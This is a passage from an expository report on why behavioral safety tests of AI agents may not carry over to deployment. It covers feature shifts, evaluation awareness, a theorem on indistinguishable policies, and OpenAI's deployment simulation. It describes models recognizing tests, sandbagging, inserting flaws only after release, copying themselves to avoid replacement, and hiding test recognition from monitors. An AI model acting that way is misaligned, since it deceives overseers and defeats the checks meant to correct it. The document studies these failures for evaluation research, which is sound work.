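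Pearl and Bareinboim express such knowledge in a selection diagram. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and adds a square marker, also called *S*, pointing to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. In the dictation case, *S* points to message length, and in the other case it points to task complexity. A set of features is sufficient, or "S-admissible", if it blocks every path from *S* to the outcome. Taking task complexity into account, for example, blocks the path that runs from *S* through complexity to failure.

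Adding a feature to the list is not always safer, because a path through a variable where two arrows meet is closed until we condition on that variable. In the dictation case, both *S* and complexity point to message length, so conditioning on length opens the path between them. A long test message was probably about a complex task, whereas a long dictated one probably was not. Test and deployment episodes with messages of the same length therefore differ in complexity, even though the two groups didn't differ before we sorted by length.

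An analyst who leaves the square off a variable assumes that its causes work the same way in both populations. If every variable has a square, nothing carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues similarly that, for language models, past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces users' next messages, so any claim about the probability of good performance needs substantive assumptions linking the test to future use.

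### Features of an agent test

To decide which features of the test must persist, the company can run pairs of episodes that differ in only one feature. If the failure rates differ, that feature matters.

Wording is the easiest feature to vary, and it often matters. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, results generalize so poorly across wordings that researchers must often limit a claim to the exact wording they used. Researchers also rarely check other versions. The company could have customers, or people who have never seen the test, rewrite the test's requests. It should also vary the wording of the agent's environment, including the names of tools. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of 5,874 tasks in which models have an opportunity to do something dangerous, models were consistently more inclined to do it when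 the tools' names did not signal a risk. An agent may treat a tool that the testers call "send_confidential_externally" differently from one that a customer calls "sync".

The source of a request includes the person making it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes most safety evaluations for testing isolated prompts without considering who is asking or why, although safety depends on both. Giving the agent the same request from an office manager and from a recently dismissed employee would show whether its behavior depends on the user, and whether it should.

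Longer episodes, like longer conversations, have more chances to fail. If the chance of failure is a constant 0.1% per step, 18% of 200-step episodes will contain a failure. The company can check whether the chance is constant by comparing failure rates in early and late steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite research in which models made more mistakes when their earlier responses already contained some. They also cite jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. One method that escalated gradually over a conversation succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. An agent's own actions partly determine how long an episode lasts, so the company can't forecast episode length from customers' requests alone.

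To test the effect of a tool, the company can run the same tasks with and without it, but limits on resources are easier to overlook. Suppose the test stops each episode after a fixed amount of text, and customers' episodes have no such limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that the resulting problem depends on what testers claim to measure. If they claim to measure a particular combination of model, supporting software and budget, the limit makes it uncertain whether the result holds in other settings. If they claim to measure what the model can do, the limit may make the measurement itself invalid. In a safety test, the limit could hide every failure that would have come after the cutoff.

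Simulated consequences are a convenience that the company may have to give up gradually. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates simulated test environments for agents, offers precise control over the variables and makes it easier to see why an agent failed. It lacks the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real settings, and the conflicts they create between finishing a task and obeying a safety rule. Its developers propose first adding tool failures to the simulator, then connecting selected scenarios to test versions of real applications, and finally running the agent in limited real workflows, with a person approving consequential actions. Each stage provides a comparison with the one before. But the last still differs from a deployment in which no one approves anything, so the company should score what the agent attempts and not only what the approver lets through. (What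 simulation does to measured behavior belongs with the question of where test cases come from.)

Stakes matter too, and *PropensityBench* varies one form of them systematically by putting models under six kinds of pressure to complete a task, each at 55 levels of intensity. Models with a low inclination to dangerous behavior without pressure showed a much higher one under it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. The company's friendly test tasks probably put little pressure on the agent, whereas a customer with a deadline in ten minutes will put a lot. Running the same tasks with a deadline, a threatened loss or repeated failures would show how much this difference matters.

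Other agents could change the result even if they are copies of the same model. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that language-model agents reproduced human behavior in bargaining games and in Milgram's obedience experiments, but not the wisdom of crowds. The average of many people's guesses is accurate because their errors are independent, and the agents' errors were not. Suppose the company has a second copy of its agent approve each action, and each copy misjudges 2% of requests. About 400 bad actions per million requests will get through if the copies' errors are independent, but 20,000 will if they always make the same errors. Testing each copy alone would not distinguish the two cases, so the testers would have to run them together.

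If the company changes the model version or instructions on release day, the test and deployment also lack overlap, because every deployment episode has a feature that no test episode had. To fix this, the company can rerun the old test episodes with the new version or instructions and compare the results case by case. Customers often add their own instructions, so the company also needs to test with a sample of those.

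User adaptation differs from the other features because it changes the mix of cases after the agent is released. Suppose one phrasing makes the agent fail half the time, and one customer episode in 100,000 contains it. That causes about 5 failures per million episodes. If someone posts the phrasing online and its share rises to one in 1,000, it causes about 500. The agent still fails half the time on that phrasing, but the phrasing has become more common because of how the agent behaved. Before release, the company could let testers try repeatedly, learn from each refusal and share what works. If their success rate rises from one day to the next, testing with a fixed set of prompts will underestimate the risk.

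### What a questionnaire leaves out

Testers can leave out nearly all of these features and still publish a safety score. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize tests that describe a hypothetical situation to a language model in a short text, usually offer it fixed answers, and rate its choice. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. The company's version would describe a customer's confidential contract and ask the model whether it would send the contract to an outside address, and testers could easily collect three thousand correct answers this way.

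The paper distinguishes a capability, which is what a model can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Safety is a broad propensity. A questionnaire about people's extraversion is valid only if high scorers also behave in an extraverted way, and a questionnaire about a model's safety likewise has to predict its behavior. Predicting behavior from the answers requires two assumptions. *Scaffold-generalization* means that the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold, the software that supplies an agent's inputs and turns its outputs into actions. *Situation-generalization* means that its behavior carries over to all the relevant real situations. The paper mainly disputes the first assumption, on four grounds.

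The first is inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate this with a model that learns it will be replaced by a version with more safety training. The questionnaire states this directly and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. The agent instead sees a screen of office messages and documents, including messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and an e-mail announcing a new model. It would have to work out that the e-mail concerns its own replacement and that it has a chance to act. Models also often change their answers after small, meaningless changes in the input, and neither larger models nor further training has removed the problem.

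The second difference is in outputs. The model picks an answer on the questionnaire, but an agent builds up its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless. The third is interaction. The agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts to them, so some problems become visible only after many steps. The fourth is internal processing, since the scaffold supplies memory and prompts the model to plan. In one experiment the paper cites, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

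Much of this evidence concerns capabilities, and a scaffold that helps a model solve puzzles need not make it less safe. Research on harmful requests, which the paper also cites, provides more direct evidence. Models that usually refused such requests in a chat often carried them out when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study, a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. This directly violates the first condition above, because the outcome still depends on whether the episode is a chat or an agentic task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat scaffold-generalization as an open empirical question.

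Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss two ways to defend inferring what a model would do in a real situation from its response to a description of one. The first assumes that the model responds to the description as it would to the situation. They reply that this requires its internal states to be the same in both, which is hard to believe when small changes of wording alter its answers, and harder still if it can tell that it is in a test. The second treats the response as the model's prediction of what it would do, which requires the model to know this and report it honestly. Training data collected before a model exists cannot contain records of its behavior. The two authors concede that some models can predict simple features of their own responses better than other models can predict them, but doubt that this ability extends to whole episodes with tools. Even if it did, a model might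 tell the testers what they want to hear. And if it gives different predictions for two descriptions of one situation, at least one is wrong.

They conclude that testers should put agents in realistic situations with genuine opportunities to misbehave. They also propose checking the test on models deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test catches those models often enough across different scaffolds and situations, testers can at least reject the hypothesis that it detects nothing.

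Even realistic tests leave open whether behavior generalizes from the tested situations to others, and the paper's evidence about wording suggests that it may not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that most evaluations have this problem and that we don't yet have enough evidence to justify claims about a broad propensity such as safety. A few drives may show that a car is safe, because it will behave in much the same way elsewhere, but they think we can't assume this of an agent. The company's claim is easier to justify than a benchmark's claim about "trustworthiness", because it covers one kind of failure in one scaffold that the company controls. The company loses that advantage if outside developers build the model into their own software.

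### Whether behavior can show which features matter

By 2023 some alignment researchers were arguing that behavioral tests are the wrong basis for judging whether a model is safe. Catching a model that tries to deceive its testers means outwitting a capable opponent, which may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive anyone. Capabilities are easier to test because developers can train a model further on a task, which pushes it to reveal what it can do. A deceptive model that acts well during training already gets good scores, so training does not push it to reveal its deception. These researchers proposed that, alongside behavioral tests, evaluators should check whether a developer's staff can explain what sort of model they have and why training produced it, with stricter demands for more capable models. They admitted that nobody knew how to demonstrate such understanding.

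The proposal has a counterpart in the philosophy of induction. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that there are no universal rules of inductive inference, and that facts about a particular domain license the inferences we can draw in it. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) recounts his example of melting points. If some samples of bismuth melt at a certain temperature, we can infer that all bismuth does, because chemical elements generally have fixed melting points. The same inference about wax is weak, even from the same number of samples, because waxes generally do not have fixed melting points. We can judge the risk of an induction by checking the fact that licenses it.

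The company can learn facts of this kind about its permission system by reading the code. It would be just as useful if the model treated a request the same way however the customer worded it, but the evidence on wording suggests that it often doesn't, so a test result for one wording may not hold for another.

Norton's account has critics. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that giving up universal principles does not by itself protect us from the skeptic, who can ask what justifies each local fact. We learned that elements have fixed melting points, for example, by an earlier induction. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses Richard Dawid's objection that some inductions are intuitively reasonable although no local fact could justify them. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes between theories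 of induction come from different judgments about the proper standards and aims of induction. The manager and the engineer could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about how much evidence a release requires. The skeptic's objection applies to every method the company could use, but a disagreement about standards is a particular problem for the company because checking more facts would not settle it.

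A tester can reply to both Norton and the alignment researchers that experiments on behavior also reveal which features matter. If she changes only the deadline and the failure rate goes up, she has learned that deadlines affect the agent, without looking inside it. *PropensityBench* found the effects of pressure and tool names this way. This is consistent with Norton's view, because such a finding is itself a fact about a particular domain and can justify an inference to customers with deadlines.

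This reply is largely right, but the comparison needs many more episodes when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 430 episodes with the deadline and 430 without it. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, she needs about 23,500 of each.

Features can also act together. Suppose the agent's scaffold drops the oldest instructions when its memory fills up, including the one that forbids sending files outside the company. The agent will then obey a hostile e-mail asking for files only if the e-mail arrives late in a long episode. It will pass tests that have hostile e-mails in short episodes, and tests that have long episodes without hostile e-mails. Testing every combination of nine features with two settings each would take 512 kinds of episode. An engineer who knows how the memory works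 can test the failing combination first, so understanding the agent helps even if she still needs a behavioral test to confirm the failure.

Varying features can't reveal the effect of one that nobody thought to vary. If each test ran on a fresh account, no number of experiments with wording, tools and deadlines would uncover the login that expires after 5,000 episodes. Testers know about other features but can't vary them. The company can't test its agent under next year's conditions now, or give it a million real customers without releasing it. And every episode in which a tester varies something is still a test, so her experiments hold *S* constant. If the agent behaves differently when it notices that it is being tested, she could find that no other feature matters and still be wrong about deployment.

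An explanation of how the agent works could in principle cover these cases. But the engineer cannot read the model's weights the way she reads the permission system's code, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand the internals of such models well enough to use them for rigorous safety evaluation.

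## Asking whether the system can tell it is being tested

The tester observed the agent only in tests, which is harmless if the agent responds to a test as it would to the same work for a customer. By contrast, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) recall in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. Repeating such a test would have produced the same low reading each time.

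*Test recognition* occurs when a system detects, from any cue, that it is probably being tested. The literature usually calls this evaluation awareness. It does not require consciousness or an intention to deceive. For example, the software in some diesel cars recognized emissions tests.

### How a test changes the outcome

If an agent recognizes tests and behaves better in them, being tested is one of the causes of a clean episode, whereas observing an emerald does not affect its color. For such an agent, "clean" is not observation-independent, because learning that an episode was clean makes it more likely that the episode was a test.

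If the company could tell in every episode whether the agent thought it was being tested, it could treat that as one more feature and reweight the test results to match deployment. Suppose the agent recognizes 60% of test episodes as tests, and fails in 0.1% of those and 1% of the others. The test failure rate is 0.46%. If the agent also mistakes 5% of customers' episodes for tests, and nothing else differs, the deployment failure rate will be 0.955%, about twice as high. This correction works only if the agent fails to recognize some of the tests, because otherwise the company has no data on how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

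Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, distinguishes two ways behavior can depend on the test. The dependence is incidental if the system handles test inputs differently merely because they look different, as when an agent does better on the testers' tidy files. It is strategic if the system uses these visible differences to pursue different aims in different settings.

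Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example of a model reasoning about whether it is being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, read in documents that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that this "seems like a test of ethical behavior", and it submitted correct answers. A tester who saw only the answers would have recorded no misbehavior.

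The company can find incidental dependence by varying the cue, for example by giving the agent messier files. Strategic dependence is harder to remove, because an agent that infers from one cue that it is being tested can infer it from others. Strategic dependence also tends to push the result toward whatever the agent thinks counts as passing.

The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment on digital organisms whose designers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes, as a strategic agent would have chosen to do, although none of them reasoned about the checks.

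### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro asks whether a test record can show which of several possible agents the company has. A *history* is the record of inputs an agent has received and actions it has taken. A test procedure *E* can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would act after every possible history, including those that no test contains. It does this through a policy

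π_θ(a | h, z),

the probability of action *a* given the history *h* and a signal *z*. The signal is anything available to the agent that is correlated with being in the test, such as the format of the prompt. An agent is evaluation-aware, in his sense, if its policy depends on such a signal.

Two hypotheses are equivalent under *E* if they give every possible test record the same probability. The *indistinguishability set* of a hypothesis contains all the hypotheses equivalent to it under *E*. The test can verify the hypothesis only if the set has no other members.

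The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The testers observe behavior only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies respond to the signal.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on H_E and diverge outside it.

It concludes that no behavioral test using procedure *E* can tell θ from θ′. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test history with actions a₁ to aₜ and inputs o₁ to oₜ as

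∫ P(z | E) ∏ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

The test procedure fixes the probabilities of the signal and the inputs, so only the last factor depends on the hypothesis. That factor is the same for θ and θ′ for every history in H_E and every signal that occurs in the test. The integrals are therefore equal, so each test record has the same probability under both hypotheses and cannot change the odds between them.

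The proof requires agreement only for signals that occur in the test, so it also covers an agent that treats the same request differently when those signals are absent. Even if the company tested every request that customers will ever make, the results would not show whether the agent behaves the same way in deployment.

Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid containing lava, where blue guardrails mark the bridge in every test layout but only half of the deployment layouts. A policy that avoids lava regardless of the rails failed in 0.009% of 100,000 test episodes, and a policy that takes a risky shortcut where rails are sparse failed in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that behaves differently depending on an explicit evaluation signal. This shows that such systems can exist,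 but not that ordinary training is likely to produce them.

He also derives a limit on how far behavior can diverge. If an agent's only information about whether it is in a test comes from what it observes, its behavior can differ between test and deployment by at most

√(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) measures how much the agent's observations *Z* reveal about the setting *R*. It is zero if they reveal nothing. The difference here is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any action.

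Suppose the only difference between the settings is a yes-or-no cue that appears in 57% of test episodes and 43% of deployment episodes. The limit on the gap in behavior is then 14 percentage points, though an agent that ignores the cue will show no gap. But the company's claim allows only one unauthorized action in 10,000 episodes. For the formula alone to keep the gap within that margin, the cue's frequencies in tests and deployment would have to differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The limit is much more useful for the permission system, which sees no such cue.

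Santos-Grueiro grants that tests can find failures, filter out incompetent systems and put bounds on behavior within the conditions they cover. He calls a passed test necessary but insufficient evidence of latent alignment, his term for a system following the intended norms in every setting, and he does not treat good behavior as evidence of deception. If a system could not respond to context at all, a test might even identify its policy.

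### Whether this is only the old problem of induction

A skeptical reader could call the theorem trivial. Its third assumption posits two hypotheses that agree on everything the testers observe, so the observations can't separate them. Every finite test has this limitation. The hypothesis "all emeralds are grue" also fits every observation made so far, yet people still expect emeralds to be green.

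This seems right as a point about logic, but the two cases differ in how probable the rival hypothesis is. Nobody knows of a process that would make unobserved emeralds blue, and even Neth's bound on the prior probability of all-grue assumes that color doesn't depend on observation. An agent that behaves well only in tests needs cues that distinguish tests from real work, the ability to detect them and a tendency to act on them. Researchers can look for each of these, and a positive finding turns the rival hypothesis from a logical possibility into one with a known mechanism.

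After her clean tests, the security engineer put the odds at five to one (83% to 17%) that the agent is always clean rather than clean only in tests. She now learns that the agent can recognize tests. An agent that is clean only in tests must have this ability, and she thinks an agent that is always clean would have a one-in-four chance of having it. The odds fall to five to four, and her probability that the agent is clean only in tests rises to 44%.

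Her one-in-four figure matters a lot, because if nearly all capable models recognize tests, including the well-behaved ones, recognition is weak evidence of which kind she has. She would then need evidence about what the agent does when it recognizes a test.

### Treating the agent as a possible strategist

Kovařík and colleagues argue that tests will stop being informative about advanced systems unless testers account for strategic behavior. They reason that the ingredients of such behavior (undesirable goals, strategic reasoning and knowledge of one's own situation) have each appeared to some degree, and that developers are trying to build more capable systems. They do not claim that current systems are skilled strategists. They also argue that game theory can expose hidden assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

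They illustrate this with a coding assistant that might insert security flaws. A company runs 1,000 tests on the assistant and plans to use it 10,000 times if it is released. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to insert flaws once released, and will release it only if no test reveals a flaw. A simple safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant would insert a flaw in 1% of its tasks, in both testing and deployment. If all 1,000 tests are clean, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

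That figure depends on the 1% being fixed. If the assistant can always tell tests from deployment and cares only about what happens after release, it is certain to pass, and the test is uninformative. If it cannot tell them apart, it must behave the same way in both. Under the paper's simplest assumptions about its goals, its best strategy is then to limit itself to 1 flaw in 1,001 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing, so the test catches most such assistants, and the company should expect about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses from one that passes.

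For the office agent, with 3,000 tests and a million deployment episodes, the same formula gives about 333 unauthorized actions if the agent passes. This exceeds the company's limit of 100, but it is a tiny fraction of what an unrestrained agent could do. Making tests and deployment hard to tell apart is therefore valuable even if the agent's goals are bad.

Between these extremes, the value of extra tests depends on where the cues that distinguish testing from deployment appear. In the paper's model, extra tests may add nothing if deployment often contains something that could never occur in a test, but they can still help if the cues appear only in tests. The paper also considers evaluators who cannot recognize some of the harm, a problem that no number of tests can fix.

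The paper recommends designing tests to withstand strategic behavior unless there is compelling evidence that a system's relevant abilities are limited and that nothing else, such as selection during training, could produce the same effect. It recommends research on how to measure and forecast how well models understand their situation, how to keep test material out of their training data, and whether better AI will improve testers' ability to make realistic tests faster than it improves models' ability to recognize them. It also suggests building systems that are easier to evaluate, for example by using formal verification to limit their available actions, as the company's permission system does on a smaller scale.

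Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence because testers might not notice scheming when it begins, and remedies may take time to develop. They have less to say against the opposite worry, that tests will fail for much more capable systems and meanwhile create false confidence, and they say the evidence is far from conclusive. They also warn against taking their models too literally. For example, the model with indistinguishable tests seems to imply that enough tests can make the harm as small as we like, which is false if the agent can sometimes be sure it is in deployment.

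### Measured rates of recognition

Researchers measure recognition in two ways. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and count mentions of a test. They also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, read the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 at successive points in a phase of capabilities training that came before any safety training. The phase contained no alignment tests, but the share of safety-test samples in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not developed a general habit of mentioning alignment tests.

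Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI in tests and in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports how often those models said they recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives recognition rates based on the model's activations as well as its text.

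| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in capability training | Samples that mention an alignment test | 2% |
| o3, late in capability training | Samples that mention an alignment test | 20.6% |
| Six OpenAI models, safety test | Cases that mention an evaluation | 57.0–83.7% |
| Six OpenAI models, real use | Cases that mention an evaluation | 4.6–23.5% |
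| Claude Mythos Preview, safety tests | Transcripts with internal signs of recognition | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, safety audits | Single turns with spoken or internal signs | 7.6% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tests, methods and units differ. For example, a transcript can contain many turns, so we would expect the rate per transcript to be higher than the rate per turn. The figures for real use show that models also mistake real work for tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found much lower rates in other samples of traffic. They confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader category than test recognition, in about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses. They caution that the two rates come from different models.

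Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra showed. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, describes recognition as much higher than before, with mixed evidence about its effect. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that recognition increases with each generation, and that a test environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. More powerful models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behavior.

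OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and detect regressions. But if a new version recognizes more of the test cases as tests than the old one did, a better score may be partly due to that. The company would have the same problem when it reruns its 3,000 episodes on a new version of the agent.

### What recognition does to behavior

Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings in a safety test and in similar decisions from anonymized Codex records. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that agents behave better when they recognize a test. A company that projected the test rate to real use would have overestimated failures.

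The models' guesses about what the test measured mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where their reasoning identified the right objective, respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of attempts where they took the objective to be resisting malicious instructions. The overall rate was 46.1%. Because these attempts may have differed in other ways, Hsu and Arnesen also tested whether the guess caused the result by changing what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

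If this holds for other agents, a yes-or-no measure of recognition is too crude for the reweighting described earlier, because the company would also have to know which test the agent thought it was in. The study covers only six models, and it describes its matching of test cases to real cases as approximate.

To isolate the effect of test recognition, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to it in a model, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more cooperative with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more likely to take part in misuse than its tests suggested. But it also considered that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users.

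*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises a more general difficulty with such experiments. Some of a model's internal components contribute both to recognizing tests and to refusing requests, so suppressing them can reduce refusals directly, even if the model's beliefs about being tested play no part. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a change in behavior alone whether the intervention worked by changing those beliefs or by reducing refusals directly.

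Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and other work in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognizing a test and acting on the recognition as separate traits. It cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning the difference in how often a model complies depending on whether it takes its outputs to be observed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports only modest behavioral effects from recognition and from reasoning about grading, but calls both trends worth watching.

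The company therefore cannot take a standard correction from the literature, because the published effects differ in direction as well as size. Even a 1% compliance gap, which is small by the standards of these studies, would be a hundred times the failure rate the company has promised.

### Recognition that does not appear in the text

Most of the rates above count only recognition that a model writes down. A model can also represent a distinction between tests and deployment internally without mentioning it, and a reader of the log cannot see this. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, internal signs alone indicated recognition in 6.5% of turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Reading only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with recognition. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

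*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models from four families and found that all of them distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment. However, a model can represent this difference without it affecting what the model does. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that the card underestimates the model's recognition of testing because it relies on written reasoning. The post concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

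A fall in how often a model states that it recognizes a test is especially hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used one test that checks whether a model falsifies logs. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in this test, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and the researchers could not yet tell which. In a test with an impossible coding task, the same kind of reasoning barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

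Incomplete measurement also weakens the company's correction. In the earlier example, the agent took 60% of tests and 5% of customers' episodes to be tests, and its real deployment failure rate was 0.955%. If the agent mentions this belief in only half of those cases in each setting, the company will count half of the recognized tests as unrecognized. Reweighting by what the agent mentions would then give an estimate of 0.60%, and the logs would not show the error.

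Internal measurements can reduce this error, but someone has to check them too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model built for this check. A marker shows, for each prompt, whether the model inferred that it was being tested, so researchers can compare detection methods against a known answer. Predicting from those results how well a method would work on the company's agent is another problem of projection.

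Suppose the engineer has only the logs. She reads all 3,000 and finds no mention of a test, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent that recognizes tests never mentions them. Her probability that the agent is clean only in tests falls from 17% to about 10%. It would have fallen to zero if she were sure that an agent always writes down what it recognizes.

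## Drawing test cases from real use

The engineer had to search 3,000 logs for signs that the agent had recognized a test because her colleagues had made up the test episodes, and made-up episodes often look like tests. The company could instead build episodes from customers' requests to an earlier version of the agent. OpenAI published a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with the rates of misbehavior measured after release.

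### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose a developer has an old model in use and may release a new one. It samples user messages from recent conversations with the old model, giving every eligible message the same chance, and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message. This part of the conversation, the opening, may run to many turns. Random sampling makes the openings exchangeable with the rest of the old model's eligible traffic. The developer doesn't have to list the relevant features and reweight by them, because long files, odd phrasings and features nobody has thought of turn up in roughly their real proportions.

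But the forecast concerns the new model's traffic, so the developer also has to judge that the openings people bring to the new model will be exchangeable with those they brought to the old one. That judgment fails if customers notice that the new model handles spreadsheets better and send it more of them. It also fails to some extent for any long conversation, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in the opening, whereas after release the new model will have written its own.

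The new model then writes the next reply to each opening, in software that imitates the product. The developer assumes that test and deployment episodes are exchangeable given their features, which here are the whole opening. This means that for any given opening, the new model must be as likely to misbehave in the simulation as in the product. A simulated browser that returns nothing where the real one would return a page can break this condition, and so can any sign that the conversation is a replay.

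We can write both judgments in one comparison. For a given kind of misbehavior,

forecast = Σ P_old(h) × P(misbehavior | h, simulation)

actual rate = Σ P_new(h) × P(misbehavior | h, deployment),

where the sums run over all openings *h*, and P_old(h) and P_new(h) are the shares of each opening in the two models' traffic. If both factors match, the forecast is right apart from sampling error. If neither matches, it may still come out right because the two errors happen to cancel.

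Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. A single example shows that the model can misbehave in that way, without any judgment about exchangeability. Finding nothing is evidence against such misbehavior only to the extent that the audit would have detected it.

Another model then grades each reply for each kind of misbehavior, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. If the grader makes mistakes equally often on simulated and real replies, the forecast of the *flagged* rate still holds, but comparing the two rates won't reveal those shared mistakes. The developer freezes the forecasts and the grader's instructions before looking at any outcomes, so that the same property is measured in simulated and real replies and analysts can't adjust a forecast to fit the result.

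After release, the developer runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the results with its forecast. If it uses the forecast errors to judge how far to trust its next forecast, it treats model releases as exchangeable, and it has only a handful of releases to go on.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, but analyzed the earlier releases retrospectively.

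They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses a set of difficult prompts, reported in OpenAI's system cards, that were taken from real traffic because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did.

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. In 13 cases where the two methods are comparable, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective analyses. In the other four, from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice.

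Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The company could just as easily have a clean record while its real rate changed this much.

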